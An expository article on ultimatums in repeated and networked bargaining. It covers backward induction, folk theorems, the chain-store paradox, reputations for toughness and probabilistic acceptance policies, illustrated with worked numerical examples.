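# Ultimatums in repeated and networked bargaining: when reputation deters them

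## The ultimatum game and the choices that reputation can affect

An ultimatum is a demand backed by a threat to destroy a gain that both sides would have shared if the other side refuses. For example, a supplier demands a higher price from a buyer and threatens to stop deliveries that both firms depend on. Or a researcher demands a better place in the list of authors and threatens to withhold the consent the team needs to submit its paper. Carrying out the threat would also hurt the person who made it, so it is unclear whether anyone should believe it. This is a question for game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide.

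The ultimatum game, the best-known model of an ultimatum, is a single meeting between strangers. Outside the laboratory, people mostly bargain with partners they will meet again or who talk to one another. Someone who expects others to hear about an ultimatum may decide not to make one. They may also make the demand and back down when it fails, or make more demands than before because a reputation for toughness can be useful. To distinguish these outcomes, we have to split an ultimatum into separate choices and ask how reputation affects the consequences of each.

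### One offer, one answer

In the ultimatum game, a *proposer* suggests how to divide a sum of money with a *responder*. If the responder accepts, each gets the suggested share; if not, both get nothing and the game ends. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) traces the first experiment, published in 1982, to Werner Güth's wish to study the simplest possible model of strategic bargaining.

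Suppose the sum is 100 coins. Game theorists solve the game by backward induction, reasoning from the last move to the first. A responder offered one coin takes it, because the alternative is nothing. The same holds for every larger offer. The proposer foresees this, offers one coin and keeps 99. (A responder offered zero gets nothing either way, so that offer might also be accepted.) This reasoning leads to a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which every player's choice is best at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches.

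The last clause of that definition excludes many outcomes that Nash equilibrium, the weaker and more common standard in game theory, allows. Suppose that the responder plans to reject anything below 40 coins and that the proposer offers exactly 40. This pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing plans alone. The same argument works for 70 coins, or for 5, and Güth and Kocher point out that every possible division of the money is a Nash equilibrium outcome. The responder loses nothing by planning to reject 39 coins as long as nobody offers 39. Once somebody does, rejecting means giving up 39 coins for nothing, so subgame perfection rules out plans of that kind. It predicts that the responder's *acceptance threshold*, the smallest offer that he or she will accept, is at most one coin.

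Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, note that the prediction assumes that both players care only about their own material payoff and that this is common knowledge. Real players don't behave as predicted. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40 per cent of the money on average, while responders rejected 16 per cent of offers. Responders rarely accept offers far below 20 per cent, according to Güth and Kocher, so a proposer who wants to maximise earnings should offer about 40 per cent or an even split.

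### Withdraw or insist

In the laboratory game, the proposer never has to carry out a threat, because under the rules both players get nothing if the responder refuses. In most real disputes, the proposer must decide after a refusal whether to carry out the threat. The researcher whose co-authors refuse can still allow the paper to be published. The wider form of the game therefore runs as follows.

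1. The proposer issues a demand or stays silent. Silence leaves the existing terms in place.
2. The others accept or reject. Acceptance gives the proposer the better terms.
3. After a rejection the proposer either *withdraws*, dropping the demand and keeping the joint gain, or *insists*, carrying out the threat and destroying it.

*Friends, Foes, and First Authors* (Bengal and Lazebnik, 2026) uses this sequence in a simulation of researchers who threaten to block joint papers. Political scientists know a similar sequence. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 2013, first published in 1994) models a crisis between states in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate.

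The third step determines whether a threat is *credible*, meaning that the person who made it would still find it worth carrying out after the other side refused the demand. A researcher who has put a year of work into the paper and would lose little by backing down has no credible threat, even if the email sounds angry. Credibility depends on everything a person cares about, not only money. In Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe's model, a responder turns down positive offers if and only if he or she has some spite, meaning that he or she minds being worse off than the other player. For a responder with enough spite, rejecting 10 coins out of 100 is the better choice, so the threat to reject them is credible.

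Bengal and Lazebnik ask when the prospect of future collaborations discourages "locally optimal ultimatums". An ultimatum is *locally optimal* if it raises its maker's expected payoff in the present negotiation, but it can still be a mistake once later negotiations are counted. The negotiations are linked by *reputational spillover*, the effect of a person's conduct in one negotiation on how other partners later treat that person. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026), in *Reputational Spillovers*, study a version in which the negotiations run side by side. One of their examples is a government in debt to several classes of creditors, where a concession to one class immediately reveals to the others that the government can compromise.

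### When issuing a demand pays

A simple rule ties these pieces together. It is a deliberate simplification and comes from no single model in the literature. Let silence be worth 0, and let

- *a* be the chance that the others accept the demand;
- *G* be what the proposer gains if they do;
- *A* be the reputational cost of a demand that succeeds, for instance because the partners resent it;
- *W* be the full cost of withdrawing after a refusal;
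- *D* be the full cost of insisting after a refusal.

"Full" means that W and D cover both the damage within the present negotiation and the damage to later ones. After a refusal a sensible proposer picks whichever exit is cheaper, so only the smaller of W and D enters the calculation. Issuing the demand pays if

a(G − A) > (1 − a) × min(W, D).

The test for whether an ultimatum is locally optimal is the same calculation with A set to zero and only the immediate parts of W and D included. Reputation deters an ultimatum when the demand passes this local test but fails the full one.

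A proposer makes a demand with G = 10 and a 30 per cent chance of acceptance. If the responder refuses, the proposer would lose 2 by withdrawing and 50 by insisting, counting only the present negotiation. The proposer would therefore withdraw, so the expected loss is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. The expected gain is 0.3 × 10 = 3.0, so the demand is locally optimal. The table shows what happens when reputation changes one or more of these numbers.

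| Situation | a | A | W | D | Expected gain | Expected cost | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reputation | 0.3 | 0 | 2 | 50 | 3.0 | 1.4 | Issue; withdraw if refused |
| Insisting ruins the proposer's name | 0.3 | 0 | 2 | 500 | 3.0 | 1.4 | Issue; withdraw if refused |
| Withdrawing also leaves a mark | 0.3 | 0 | 5 | 50 | 3.0 | 3.5 | Stay silent |
| Partners resent a demand that succeeds | 0.3 | 6 | 2 | 50 | 1.2 | 1.4 | Stay silent |
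| Backing down costs more than insisting | 0.9 | 0 | 60 | 50 | 9.0 | 5.0 | Issue; insist if refused |
| Insisting earns a valuable name | 0.3 | 0 | 2 | −5 | 3.0 | −3.5 | Issue; insist if refused |

Raising the proposer's loss from insisting tenfold changes nothing, since the proposer never meant to insist, but raising the loss from withdrawing by 3 stops the demand altogether. So a community that punishes only people who wreck joint projects may have no wrecked projects and as many ultimatums as before. Bengal and Lazebnik's far-sighted researchers issue about as many demands as short-sighted ones and never insist. To discourage demands, partners have to hold the attempt against the proposer, whether it fails (W) or succeeds (A).

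Reputational losses mostly fall in the future, so how much they matter depends on the *discount factor* δ, the weight, from 0 to 1, of the next round's payoff relative to this round's. It can also stand for the chance that another round occurs. If a proposer who withdraws an ultimatum loses 1 in every later round, those losses are worth δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ) today. In the example, the proposer also loses 2 immediately by withdrawing. With δ = 0.5, the later losses add 1, so W is 3 and the demand is still worthwhile, with an expected loss of 2.1 against a gain of 3.0. With δ = 0.75 and the same behaviour from partners, the later losses add 3, so W is 5 and the proposer stays silent.

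### What responders believe

The rule treats a as a fixed number, but responders decide whether to accept by guessing what the proposer would do after a refusal. A co-author who would lose 10 by yielding and 50 if the paper died should yield only if the chance that the proposer would insist is above one in five. If the co-author knows that W is 2 and D is 50, that chance is zero, because the proposer will withdraw. The co-author then refuses, as does everyone else with the same knowledge, and the proposer loses 2 for nothing. The demand in the example is worth issuing only if more than one in six demands succeed, which requires some responders to be unsure about W and D or to find the quarrel not worth having.

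This qualifies the point about punishing only those who insist. A higher D leaves the demand profitable as long as responders keep accepting at the same rate, a. But if the higher D also convinces them that the proposer is bluffing, a falls and the demands may stop. How much people know about one another's costs therefore matters as much as the costs themselves.

Beliefs can also work in the proposer's favour. Fearon's leaders suffer *audience costs* when they back down, meaning a political penalty from their own public that grows as the confrontation goes on. These costs raise W. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck (2011) estimated how backing down after a threat affects the approval of American presidents compared with their other options. The penalty can be so large, relative to the loss of approval from fighting, that in some circumstances a president would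 be sure to prefer a war he will not win. W is then greater than D, and an opponent who understands this has good reason to give way. In the numerical example in the fifth line of the table, the proposer loses less by insisting than by backing down, so the threat is credible, and the demand brings a large gain if acceptance rises to 90 per cent.

As the penalty for withdrawing an ultimatum rises, it can thus first discourage ultimatums and then encourage them. In *Estimating Crisis Signaling Games with Multiple Equilibria*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2021) found a U-shaped relation between audience costs and leaders' willingness to threaten economic sanctions. The same pattern may not appear among co-authors or business partners, because colleagues who remember a failed demand usually blame the person for making it, while a leader's public blames the leader for dropping it. Only blame for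 dropping a demand gives the proposer a reason to insist, because insisting avoids it.

D can be negative. A firm that lets a strike run may lose 20 on this contract and gain 25 on later ones, because other unions now expect it to hold out, so its D is −5. The right-hand side of the rule is then below zero, and the demand is worth making at any chance of acceptance, provided that success is worth having (G greater than A). Such a firm may even welcome refusal. It has acquired a *reputation for toughness*, the belief among others that a player insists on demands, or rejects poor offers, even at a loss.

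Reputation therefore has two opposite effects. Partners who have seen or heard of an ultimatum may shun its maker, which raises A, W or D, depending on what they hold against the person. Or they may yield sooner next time, which raises a and lowers D. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser describe the second effect as the standard result for two bargainers, where the mere possibility that one never concedes leads the other to concede earlier. They find that a player facing two opponents at once never does better with a single reputation across both disputes than in two separate negotiations, and sometimes does worse.

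The effect of reputation depends largely on whether the partners can leave. A scientist who dislikes a colleague's threats can write the next paper with someone else. When a government stops paying its debts, its creditors can't collect from another government instead. If they believe it will hold out, they can only choose between a poor settlement now and the same settlement later.

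## Theory: two players who meet again

In the simplest case where nobody can leave, one proposer and one responder repeatedly split a sum of money. A low offer is then an ultimatum. A proposer who offers 10 coins out of 100 is demanding 90 and threatening to leave both players with nothing if the responder refuses. The responder can discourage such offers only by rejecting some of them, and each rejection costs the responder the money offered. Whether rejecting is worth that cost depends on the rounds still to come.

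### A known last round

Suppose two players divide 100 coins ten times, and both know that the tenth time is the last. The responder might plan to reject low offers early on to get better ones later. But no offers follow round ten, so the responder accepts whatever is offered in that round, and the proposer offers next to nothing. In round nine, both players know that round ten will go this way whatever they do, so the responder gains nothing by rejecting a low offer and accepts it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first, so ten meetings produce the same result as one.

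*Evolutionary games on graphs* gives the general result that if a game has a single Nash equilibrium and players repeat it a known number of times, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is to play that equilibrium in every round. The ultimatum game has many Nash equilibria, but the argument needs only a last round with a single subgame-perfect outcome. By the same logic, a proposer cannot frighten the responder in later rounds by insisting on a demand early, at a loss. Game theorists call this the chain-store paradox, and the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* describes it as the "perverse unimportance of repetition". The name comes from the example of a chain that wants to scare off future competitors by starting a price war with the first one.

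The unravelling can fail when the players divide whole coins. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) points out that the single game then has two subgame-perfect equilibria. In one, the proposer keeps all 100 coins and the responder accepts any offer. In the other, the proposer keeps 99 and the responder rejects only an offer of zero. One coin is therefore at stake in the last round, and it can serve as a reward. Suppose the responder gets it only if they have never accepted less than the going rate. In the second-to-last round, they have a reason to reject zero and can hold out for one coin. That puts two coins at stake over the last two rounds, so one round earlier they can hold out for two, and in the rounds before that for four, eight, 16 and 32. In the eighth-to-last round, they can hold out for 64.

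All of this depends on the responder accepting or rejecting an offer of zero in the last round according to what happened earlier, even though he or she earns nothing either way. If the players can divide the money as finely as they like, the second equilibrium disappears and the unravelling is complete. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, worked out exactly which games allow a wide range of outcomes despite a known end. Roughly, the players must still have something to lose at the end.

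### An open-ended future

Now suppose no round is known to be the last. The players split a pie of 1 in every round, always in the same roles, with discount factor δ. Let f be the share the responder holds out for, and consider these plans.

- The proposer offers f in every round.
- The responder accepts f or more and rejects anything less.
- If the responder ever accepts less than f, the proposer offers zero from then on and the responder accepts everything.

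Suppose the proposer tries an offer x below f. Accepting it brings the responder x now and nothing afterwards. Rejecting it brings nothing now and f in every later round, which is worth δf/(1 − δ) today. Rejecting is therefore worthwhile if

x ≤ δf/(1 − δ).

The most tempting offers are those just below f. The responder rejects even these if δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, which means that δ is at least 1/2. If δ is the chance of another round, the responder must expect at least one more round on average. Suppose f = 0.4. With δ = 0.4, the future is worth only about 0.27, so the responder would accept an offer of 0.3 and the plan fails. With δ = 0.6, the future is worth 0.6, so the responder rejects any offer below 0.4.

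More elaborate plans don't help an impatient responder. Suppose both players have the same δ, and let V be the most that the responder can get, in total present value, in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. Rejecting an offer brings at most V one round later, which is worth δV now, so the responder accepts anything above δV. The proposer therefore never needs to offer more than δV in a round, so V cannot exceed δV/(1 − δ). When δ is below 1/2, V must be zero.

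The proposer does best to offer f, even if he or she cares nothing about the future. Offering f earns 1 − f in every round. Offering less earns nothing this round, because the responder rejects it, and still earns 1 − f in later rounds. Offering more gives money away. The offers of zero that follow a surrender also make sense for both players. The proposer has no reason to pay someone who accepts everything, and the responder gains nothing by rejecting, because a single rejection would not change later offers.

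Deterrence here therefore depends only on the responder's patience. In the example of the researcher who might withdraw an ultimatum, it depended on the proposer's δ, because partners held the failed demand against the proposer. Here nobody holds a rejected low offer against the proposer in later rounds, and only the responder's reputation is at risk.

A temporary punishment is enough if the responder is patient. If the proposer offers zero for two rounds and then returns to f, rejecting every low offer is worthwhile when δ + δ² is at least 1, which requires a δ of at least about 0.62. With three rounds of zero offers, δ must be at least about 0.54. A single round is never enough, because the responder would lose only δf, which is always less than the best offers below f. Even players with fairly short memories, like those in many evolutionary models, could therefore in principle sustain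 this arrangement.

### Deterrence is possible, not guaranteed

The share f cancels out of the condition for δ, so the same plans let a responder with δ of 1/2 or more hold out for 5, 40 or 90 per cent. At 90 per cent the responder makes the extreme demand, and the proposer gives in because 10 per cent is better than nothing. The equilibrium with the lowest offers also exists at every δ, however patient the players are. If the proposer offers zero in each round whatever has happened before, the responder gains nothing by rejecting, and if the responder accepts everything, the proposer has no reason to offer more.

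Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems because they circulated by word of mouth before anyone published them. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) restates a standard one, in which sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible combination of payoffs above a certain threshold by permanently punishing the first departure from it. This version assumes that all players see what the others did. Two bargainers easily meet that condition, but partners who hear about a bargain second-hand may not.

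The standard theorems treat each round as a simultaneous-move game, as if the responder chose an acceptance threshold before seeing the offer. This makes deterrence look too easy, because the pair could then repeat any Nash equilibrium of the single game forever, even when δ is zero. In fact, the responder sees the offer first and will reject a low one only to gain in later rounds, which is the only reason δ must be at least 1/2.

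Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1992), in *A Remark on Infinitely Repeated Extensive Games*, showed that the difference remains large in some games even when δ is close to 1, but vanishes for very patient players under a "dimensionality" condition. The condition requires, roughly, that one player's payoff can fall without the others' falling in proportion, as is the case when two people split a pie. Wen (2002), in *A Folk Theorem for Repeated Sequential Games*, dealt with sequential games in general. A player's minimax value is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player. This value can be misleading when players share the same interests, because a player who always earns the same as you won't help to punish you. Wen's "effective minimax" corrects for this, and sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs above it.

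In the ultimatum game both players' effective minimax is zero, because the proposer can offer nothing and the responder can reject everything. Wen's theorem therefore allows every division that gives both players something, which matches the derivation above. The order of moves can matter more in other games, such as those in *Repeated Games with Asynchronous Moves*, where players can act only at different times and a player's lowest equilibrium payoff depends on who moves when.

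None of these theorems identifies which division the players will settle on. *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game* (2019) calls this a weakness of the folk theorem, and *Reputation and Repeated Games* lists infinite repetition among the unsatisfactory ways to resolve the chain-store paradox. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo concludes that even in repeated games, whoever commits first can gain a great deal at the expense of those who adapt. On this view, the first player to take a hard line in a long relationship gains a lasting advantage, whether that player is fair or greedy. The range of outcomes can narrow when players are unsure what kind of player they face, but when both are fully informed, almost any outcome is still possible.

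### Accepting some low offers

A responder who rejects every offer below f loses a lot if low offers keep coming, perhaps because the proposer honestly believes that 40 per cent is fair. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, suggested a policy that loses less when the proposer can predict the responder's behaviour. The responder always accepts a fair offer and accepts lower ones with a probability just low enough to make them unprofitable for the proposer.

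The calculation takes one line. If the responder accepts x with probability p, the proposer earns p(1 − x) on average, compared with 1 − f for a fair offer. The low offer doesn't pay if

p < (1 − f)/(1 − x).

For an offer of $4 out of $10, with half as the fair share, the limit is 5/6. Yudkowsky's formula, (5/(10 − q))^1.01 for an offer of q dollars, stays slightly below the limit. Under this formula, the responder accepts $4 about 83 per cent of the time, so the proposer expects $4.98, two cents less than from an even split. The responder expects $3.32, compared with nothing from always refusing.

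Yudkowsky compared the proposal with acceptance rates from an experiment with people.

| Offer out of $10 | Highest acceptance rate that leaves the proposer no gain | Acceptance rate among people | Proposer's average earnings against those people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 63% | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 56% | 20% | $1.80 |

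At $4, people come close to the limit. They reject lower offers far more often than deterrence alone would require. People with high scores on a test of reflective thinking were more lenient, accepting $4 offers 92 per cent of the time. A proposer facing only them would earn more on average by offering $4 ($5.52) than by offering half ($4.95).

Responders may have a good reason to be harsh. Suppose most of them accept $3 with a probability of 70 per cent, which gives the proposer an average of $4.90, just low enough to deter the offer. Yudkowsky calculates that if more than one responder in 14 instead accepts $3 nine times in ten, a proposer who can't tell them apart does better by offering $3 to everyone. To deter that offer, the other responders must reject it more often.

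The same arithmetic applies to a proposer who can withdraw or insist. In the terms of the earlier rule, and if successful demands cause no resentment, an ultimatum becomes unprofitable once the chance of acceptance a falls below min(W, D)/(G + min(W, D)). For the proposer who stood to gain 10 and would lose 2 by withdrawing, this limit is the one in six found earlier. If the same proposer would lose 50 either way, the limit rises to 50/60, so the others can give in almost five times in six without making ultimatums profitable. People therefore need to refuse bluffs most of the time, but they can often yield to a threat that would badly hurt its maker. Refusal cannot deter a proposer who gains from being refused (a negative D).

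### Fairness, threats and belief

This policy and a fair offer together form a Nash equilibrium of the single game, but not a subgame-perfect one, because a responder who is offered $4 loses $4 by rejecting it. Yudkowsky relies instead on logical decision theory, a family of theories in which an agent chooses a whole policy and takes into account that others may have predicted it. He acknowledged in 2016 that nobody had formally derived the policy from such a theory. In a repeated game, the value of later offers can give the responder a reason to reject an unfair one, but only if the responder is patient.

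In practice, people also disagree about what is fair. If the proposer sincerely thinks a 6:4 split is fair and the responder thinks 5:5 is, about one deal in six fails. Yudkowsky answers that rigid refusal would be worse, because two rigid people whose ideas of a fair share were $5 and $4.99 could end up with nothing. Under his policy, a small disagreement causes a small loss and neither side gains by exaggerating.

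An earlier version of the idea used no randomness. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky proposed accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side does worse than it would under your idea of a fair one. Suppose you think 12 points each is fair, while the other player thinks you should get 11 and they should get 13. You refuse that division but agree to one that gives you 10 and them 11. Both of you get less than 12, so the other player gains nothing by asking for more. This works only if the other player actually loses something. If you respond to an unfairly low price by selling half as many goods, a buyer who can get the other half from someone else on the same terms loses nothing.

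This works well when the players' ideas of fairness are close, but some critics doubt that they will be. According to *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, there is no convincing argument for expecting superintelligent AI systems to converge on compatible notions of fairness. Kokotajlo imagines two such systems that have each resolved to punish bullies heavily. They use different formulas for a reasonable demand, so each sees the other as the bully, and they end up at war. Yudkowsky's policy is much gentler than theirs, but it protects against this outcome only if both sides adopt something like it. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases but finds the usual arguments for that belief overconfident.

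Rejecting a low offer can also look like a threat, since "I will refuse anything below half" meets the definition of an ultimatum. A commenter on Yudkowsky's earlier post said that punishing unfairness in this way "seems to be pure blackmail", but that it is worth giving in to because the person who complies gives up almost nothing.

Defenders can reply that the responder's policy leaves the proposer a fair share and a demand for $9 doesn't. The policy also applies to proposers. Yudkowsky argues that a proposer facing a robot programmed to reject anything below $9 should offer $9 at most 55 per cent of the time, so that nobody profits from building such robots. But this reply separates resistance from extortion only for people who already agree on the fair share. The two objections are the same, because someone who sincerely believes that $9 is fair would see the proposer's reluctance as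 the threat.

Finally, the proposer must know the policy and believe it. Commenters on *Probabilistic Negotiation*, which restates the idea for everyday use, pointed out that players in the usual laboratory game cannot communicate, and that a proposer may have settled on a low offer before hearing about the policy. One added that always rejecting offers below half would deter a rational proposer just as well, while a known chance of acceptance might encourage an optimist to try a low offer.

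Even a long relationship gives a proposer limited help in checking whether a responder follows a stated policy. If a responder claims to reject everything below $5, accepting $4 once shows that the claim is false. Rejecting $4 only one time in six costs the responder less money, but this policy is easier to fake. A responder who claims to follow it could be accepting $4 every time, and the proposer would need to see 17 acceptances in a row before the chance of such a run under the stated policy fell below 5 per cent.

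*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes a case in which an employer believed what an employee said about the chance of quitting. Before a performance review, the head of a risk analytics team at a financial technology company told a boss how likely they were to stay under different outcomes: 100 per cent with the top rating, 90 per cent with an average one, 70 per cent with a below-average one and 50 per cent if placed on an improvement plan. The rating was average, so the employee rolled a ten-sided die in private, and the result was to stay. The employee had offered a way to verify the roll, but the company didn't think it necessary. One commenter warned that in most workplaces the same list would destroy trust and give the employee a reputation for playing nasty games, which would make it harder to work with anyone there.

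## Theory: reputations for toughness

The results for two players who meet again assume that each knows exactly what the other wants. Then a known last round makes early toughness useless, and an open-ended future allows almost any division. Both conclusions change if one player thinks the other might be someone who never gives way. A player who would give way can exploit that uncertainty by acting stubborn.

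### The chain store and its challengers

Selten (1978) posed the problem in *The chain store paradox*, using a chain with a shop in each of many towns. In one town after another, a local firm sees what happened to earlier challengers and decides whether to open a competing shop. If it enters, the chain either shares the market or fights a price war that hurts both. The chain in effect gives every local firm an ultimatum, which it enforces by fighting and withdraws by sharing. The payoffs below are one example of those in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982).

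| What happens in one town | Local firm gets | Chain gets |
|---|---|---|
| The firm stays out | 0 | 2 |
| The firm enters and the chain shares | 0.5 | 0 |
| The firm enters and the chain fights | −0.5 | −1 |

If everyone knows these payoffs, the chain's threat unravels from the last town backwards, as in other games with a known end, so every firm enters and the chain never fights. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, note the odd consequence that even if the chain has somehow fought every challenger so far, the next one is still certain that it will share. Selten concluded that explaining people's actual behavior would require a theory of limited rationality. Kreps and Wilson instead kept the players rational and made the local firms slightly unsure about the chain.

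Suppose the firms believe there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the chain enjoys price wars and will fight every challenger. With the payoffs above, a firm enters only if it thinks the chance of a fight is at most one half. A chain that enjoys price wars is certain to fight, so each time a firm enters and the chain fights, the estimated chance that the chain enjoys price wars at least doubles. After nine fights, that estimate would be at least 512 in 1,000, which is above one half, so no other firm would enter. The chain would therefore face at most nine challengers if it fought every one.

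An ordinary chain with many towns left would accept that loss, and firms that foresee this don't challenge it. Kreps and Wilson show that a firm stays out if the estimate is above (1/2)ⁿ and enters if it is below, where n is the number of towns left, including the firm's own. (If a firm gets b from a shared market and b − 1 from a fight, the threshold is bⁿ.) With 100 towns, the first 91 firms stay out, and the chain collects 2 in each of those towns without a price war.

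The threat deters less near the end. Suppose the estimate is 1 in 10 and three towns remain. The firm enters, since 1/10 is less than 1/8. An ordinary chain now fights one time in three, so the overall chance of a fight is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4. If the chain shares, it reveals that it is ordinary, and the last two firms enter as well. If it fights, the estimate rises to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, and the next firm is indifferent between entering and staying out. In the last town an ordinary chain never fights.

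In Kreps and Wilson's model, the chain rarely has to carry out its threat. Milgrom and Roberts let the local firms differ, so that some have such poor alternatives that they enter even if they expect a price war. The chain fights these firms early on and becomes willing to share the market only when few towns remain. Milgrom and Roberts also find that a reputation is worth more, and justifies larger losses, when the chain has more towns ahead of it or cares more about the future.

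An impatient chain doesn't fight to build a reputation. A price war costs it 1 today and at best secures 2 in every later town, which is worth 2δ/(1 − δ) now. If δ is below 1/3, this is less than 1, so an ordinary chain shares at the first challenge. Firms then stay out only if they think it more likely than not that the chain enjoys fighting.

Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with observing that firms may stay out even when every one of them knows that the chain is ordinary, as long as they are unsure whether the others know it too. The chain might then fight one firm to impress the rest.

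In the earlier rule for when a demand is worth making, the chain's reputation makes the full cost of insisting (D) negative and raises the chance that others comply (a).

### A seller with hidden costs

A reputation for toughness can also protect the person who receives the ultimatums. Klaus Schmidt studied this in *Commitment through Incomplete Information in a Simple Repeated Bargaining Game* (1993). In every round, a buyer offers a price to the same seller, who accepts or rejects it. Both know which round is the last. Suppose each unit is worth 2 to the buyer and costs the seller at most 1 to make, but only the seller knows the exact cost.

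If the buyer knew that the seller's cost was 0.2, backward induction would lead to a price of 0.2 in every round, and the seller would make no profit. But if the buyer sees any chance that the cost is 1, a seller whose cost is 0.2 can refuse every price below 1, just as a seller with a cost of 1 would. The buyer then offers 1 in all but a limited number of final rounds, and the seller earns 0.8 each time.

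Pei (2023), in *Lecture 8*, gives a two-step proof. The first step limits how many low offers the seller can turn down. The buyer loses the profit from a sure sale at a price of 1 with each refusal, so a long run of low offers makes sense only if at least one has a reasonable chance of being accepted. When the seller refuses that offer, the probability the buyer assigns to the seller's cost being 1 rises by at least a fixed factor. That probability can't exceed 100%, so the buyer must eventually stop making low offers.

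The second step shows that the buyer doesn't make low offers early in the relationship. With enough rounds left, a seller whose δ is above 1/2 gains more from high prices later than from accepting a low price today. Low-cost sellers therefore refuse low offers just as high-cost sellers do, so the buyer would lose a sale and learn nothing about the seller's costs.

A δ of 1/2 was also the dividing line in the open-ended game with full information, but holding out was only one of many equilibria there. In Schmidt's game, the only outcome is that prices stay high until near the end, if a seller with a cost of 1 accepts a price of exactly 1 and every seller's decision depends only on its cost, the buyer's current estimate and the current offer.

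The buyer is also in the relationship for the long run and may be much more patient than the seller. This doesn't lower the price, but it can affect how long the final phase lasts. The theorem guarantees only that this phase doesn't grow with the length of the relationship, and the proof gives a loose upper bound on it. For a buyer with a discount factor of 0.9 who sees a 1 in 100 chance that the cost is 1, the bound is thousands of rounds, although the true number may be far smaller.

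### When both sides may be stubborn

Schmidt's buyer has no private information, and neither do the local firms in the chain-store game described above. Kreps and Wilson also considered a single local firm that might be tough and keep entering regardless of how the chain store responds. As in the game of chicken, each side keeps fighting in the hope that the other is about to give up. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) built a theory of bargaining on this kind of contest.

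Two players demand shares α₁ and α₂ of a pie of size 1, and the demands add up to more than 1. With a small probability zᵢ, player i is stubborn and never accepts less than αᵢ. An ordinary player i can imitate a stubborn one or concede, which means accepting the 1 − αⱼ that the other player's demand leaves. Only an ordinary player would propose a compromise, so proposing one reveals the player's type. Abreu and Gul show that when players can make offers frequently, a player known to be ordinary gives in almost at once to an opponent who may still be stubborn. Ordinary players therefore hold to their demands and choose only when to concede.

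Holding out reduces the value of the pie gradually, whereas rejecting an ultimatum destroys it at once. Player i discounts the future at rate rᵢ. At a rate of 0.1 a year, a share that arrives a year late is worth about 10 per cent less.

Consider player j, who is wondering whether to hold out a little longer. Waiting delays a sure share of 1 − αᵢ, which costs rⱼ(1 − αᵢ) per unit of time. If player i concedes in the meantime, player j gains the amount in dispute, αᵢ + αⱼ − 1. Player j would always wait if i were likely to concede soon, and would give up now if i were unlikely to. The contest can continue only if player i concedes at the steady rate that leaves j indifferent:

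λᵢ = rⱼ(1 − αᵢ)/(αᵢ + αⱼ − 1).

Stubborn players never concede, so the longer player i holds out, the more stubborn i appears. The probability that i is stubborn grows at the rate λᵢ and reaches 1 after a time

Tᵢ = −ln(zᵢ)/λᵢ.

Both players must be proven stubborn at the same moment. If player 2 were proven stubborn first, an ordinary player 1 would know that waiting was hopeless and would concede immediately. But an ordinary player 2 would anticipate this and stop conceding shortly beforehand, so holding out would no longer prove that player 2 was stubborn.

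In the only equilibrium, the player with the longer T, whose reputation would take longer to build, concedes immediately with positive probability. This avoids the problem because, if that player doesn't concede, their reputation jumps by enough that both reputations reach certainty at the same time. When player i has the longer T, the probability of conceding immediately is 1 − zᵢe^(λᵢTⱼ).

Suppose both players demand 0.6 and have a discount rate of 0.1. Each then concedes at a rate of 0.1 × 0.4/0.2 = 0.2. If player 1 is stubborn with probability 0.01 and player 2 with probability 0.05, the times are about 23 and 15. Player 1 therefore concedes at once with probability 1 − 0.01 × e³ ≈ 0.8. If player 1 doesn't concede at once, the estimated probability that player 1 is stubborn rises from 0.01 to 0.05, the same as player 2's. The table shows this case and three variations, with the average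 payoffs of ordinary players.

| Case | T₁ | T₂ | Who may concede at once | Payoff of player 1 | Payoff of player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 23 | 15 | Player 1, probability 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Both stubborn with probability 0.05 | 15 | 15 | Neither | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Player 2 demands 0.8 | 46 | 60 | Player 2, probability 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Player 1's discount rate is 0.05 | 23 | 30 | Player 2, probability 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

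When the players are equally matched, delay wastes a fifth of the value they are bargaining over. Each would do better with an even split, but neither can propose one without appearing weak.

Player 2 loses by demanding 0.8. A greedier player leaves the opponent less, so the opponent gives up less by waiting. To keep the opponent indifferent, the greedy player has to concede more slowly, which makes holding out weaker evidence of stubbornness. In this example, this effect is large enough to reverse which player is under pressure to concede at the start. The calculation assumes that a stubborn demand for 0.8 is as likely as one for 0.6. If people thought it less likely, player 2 would do even worse.

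Patience helps player 1 in a similarly indirect way. A more patient player 1 loses less by waiting, so player 2 must concede more slowly to keep player 1 indifferent between waiting and conceding, and therefore builds a reputation more slowly.

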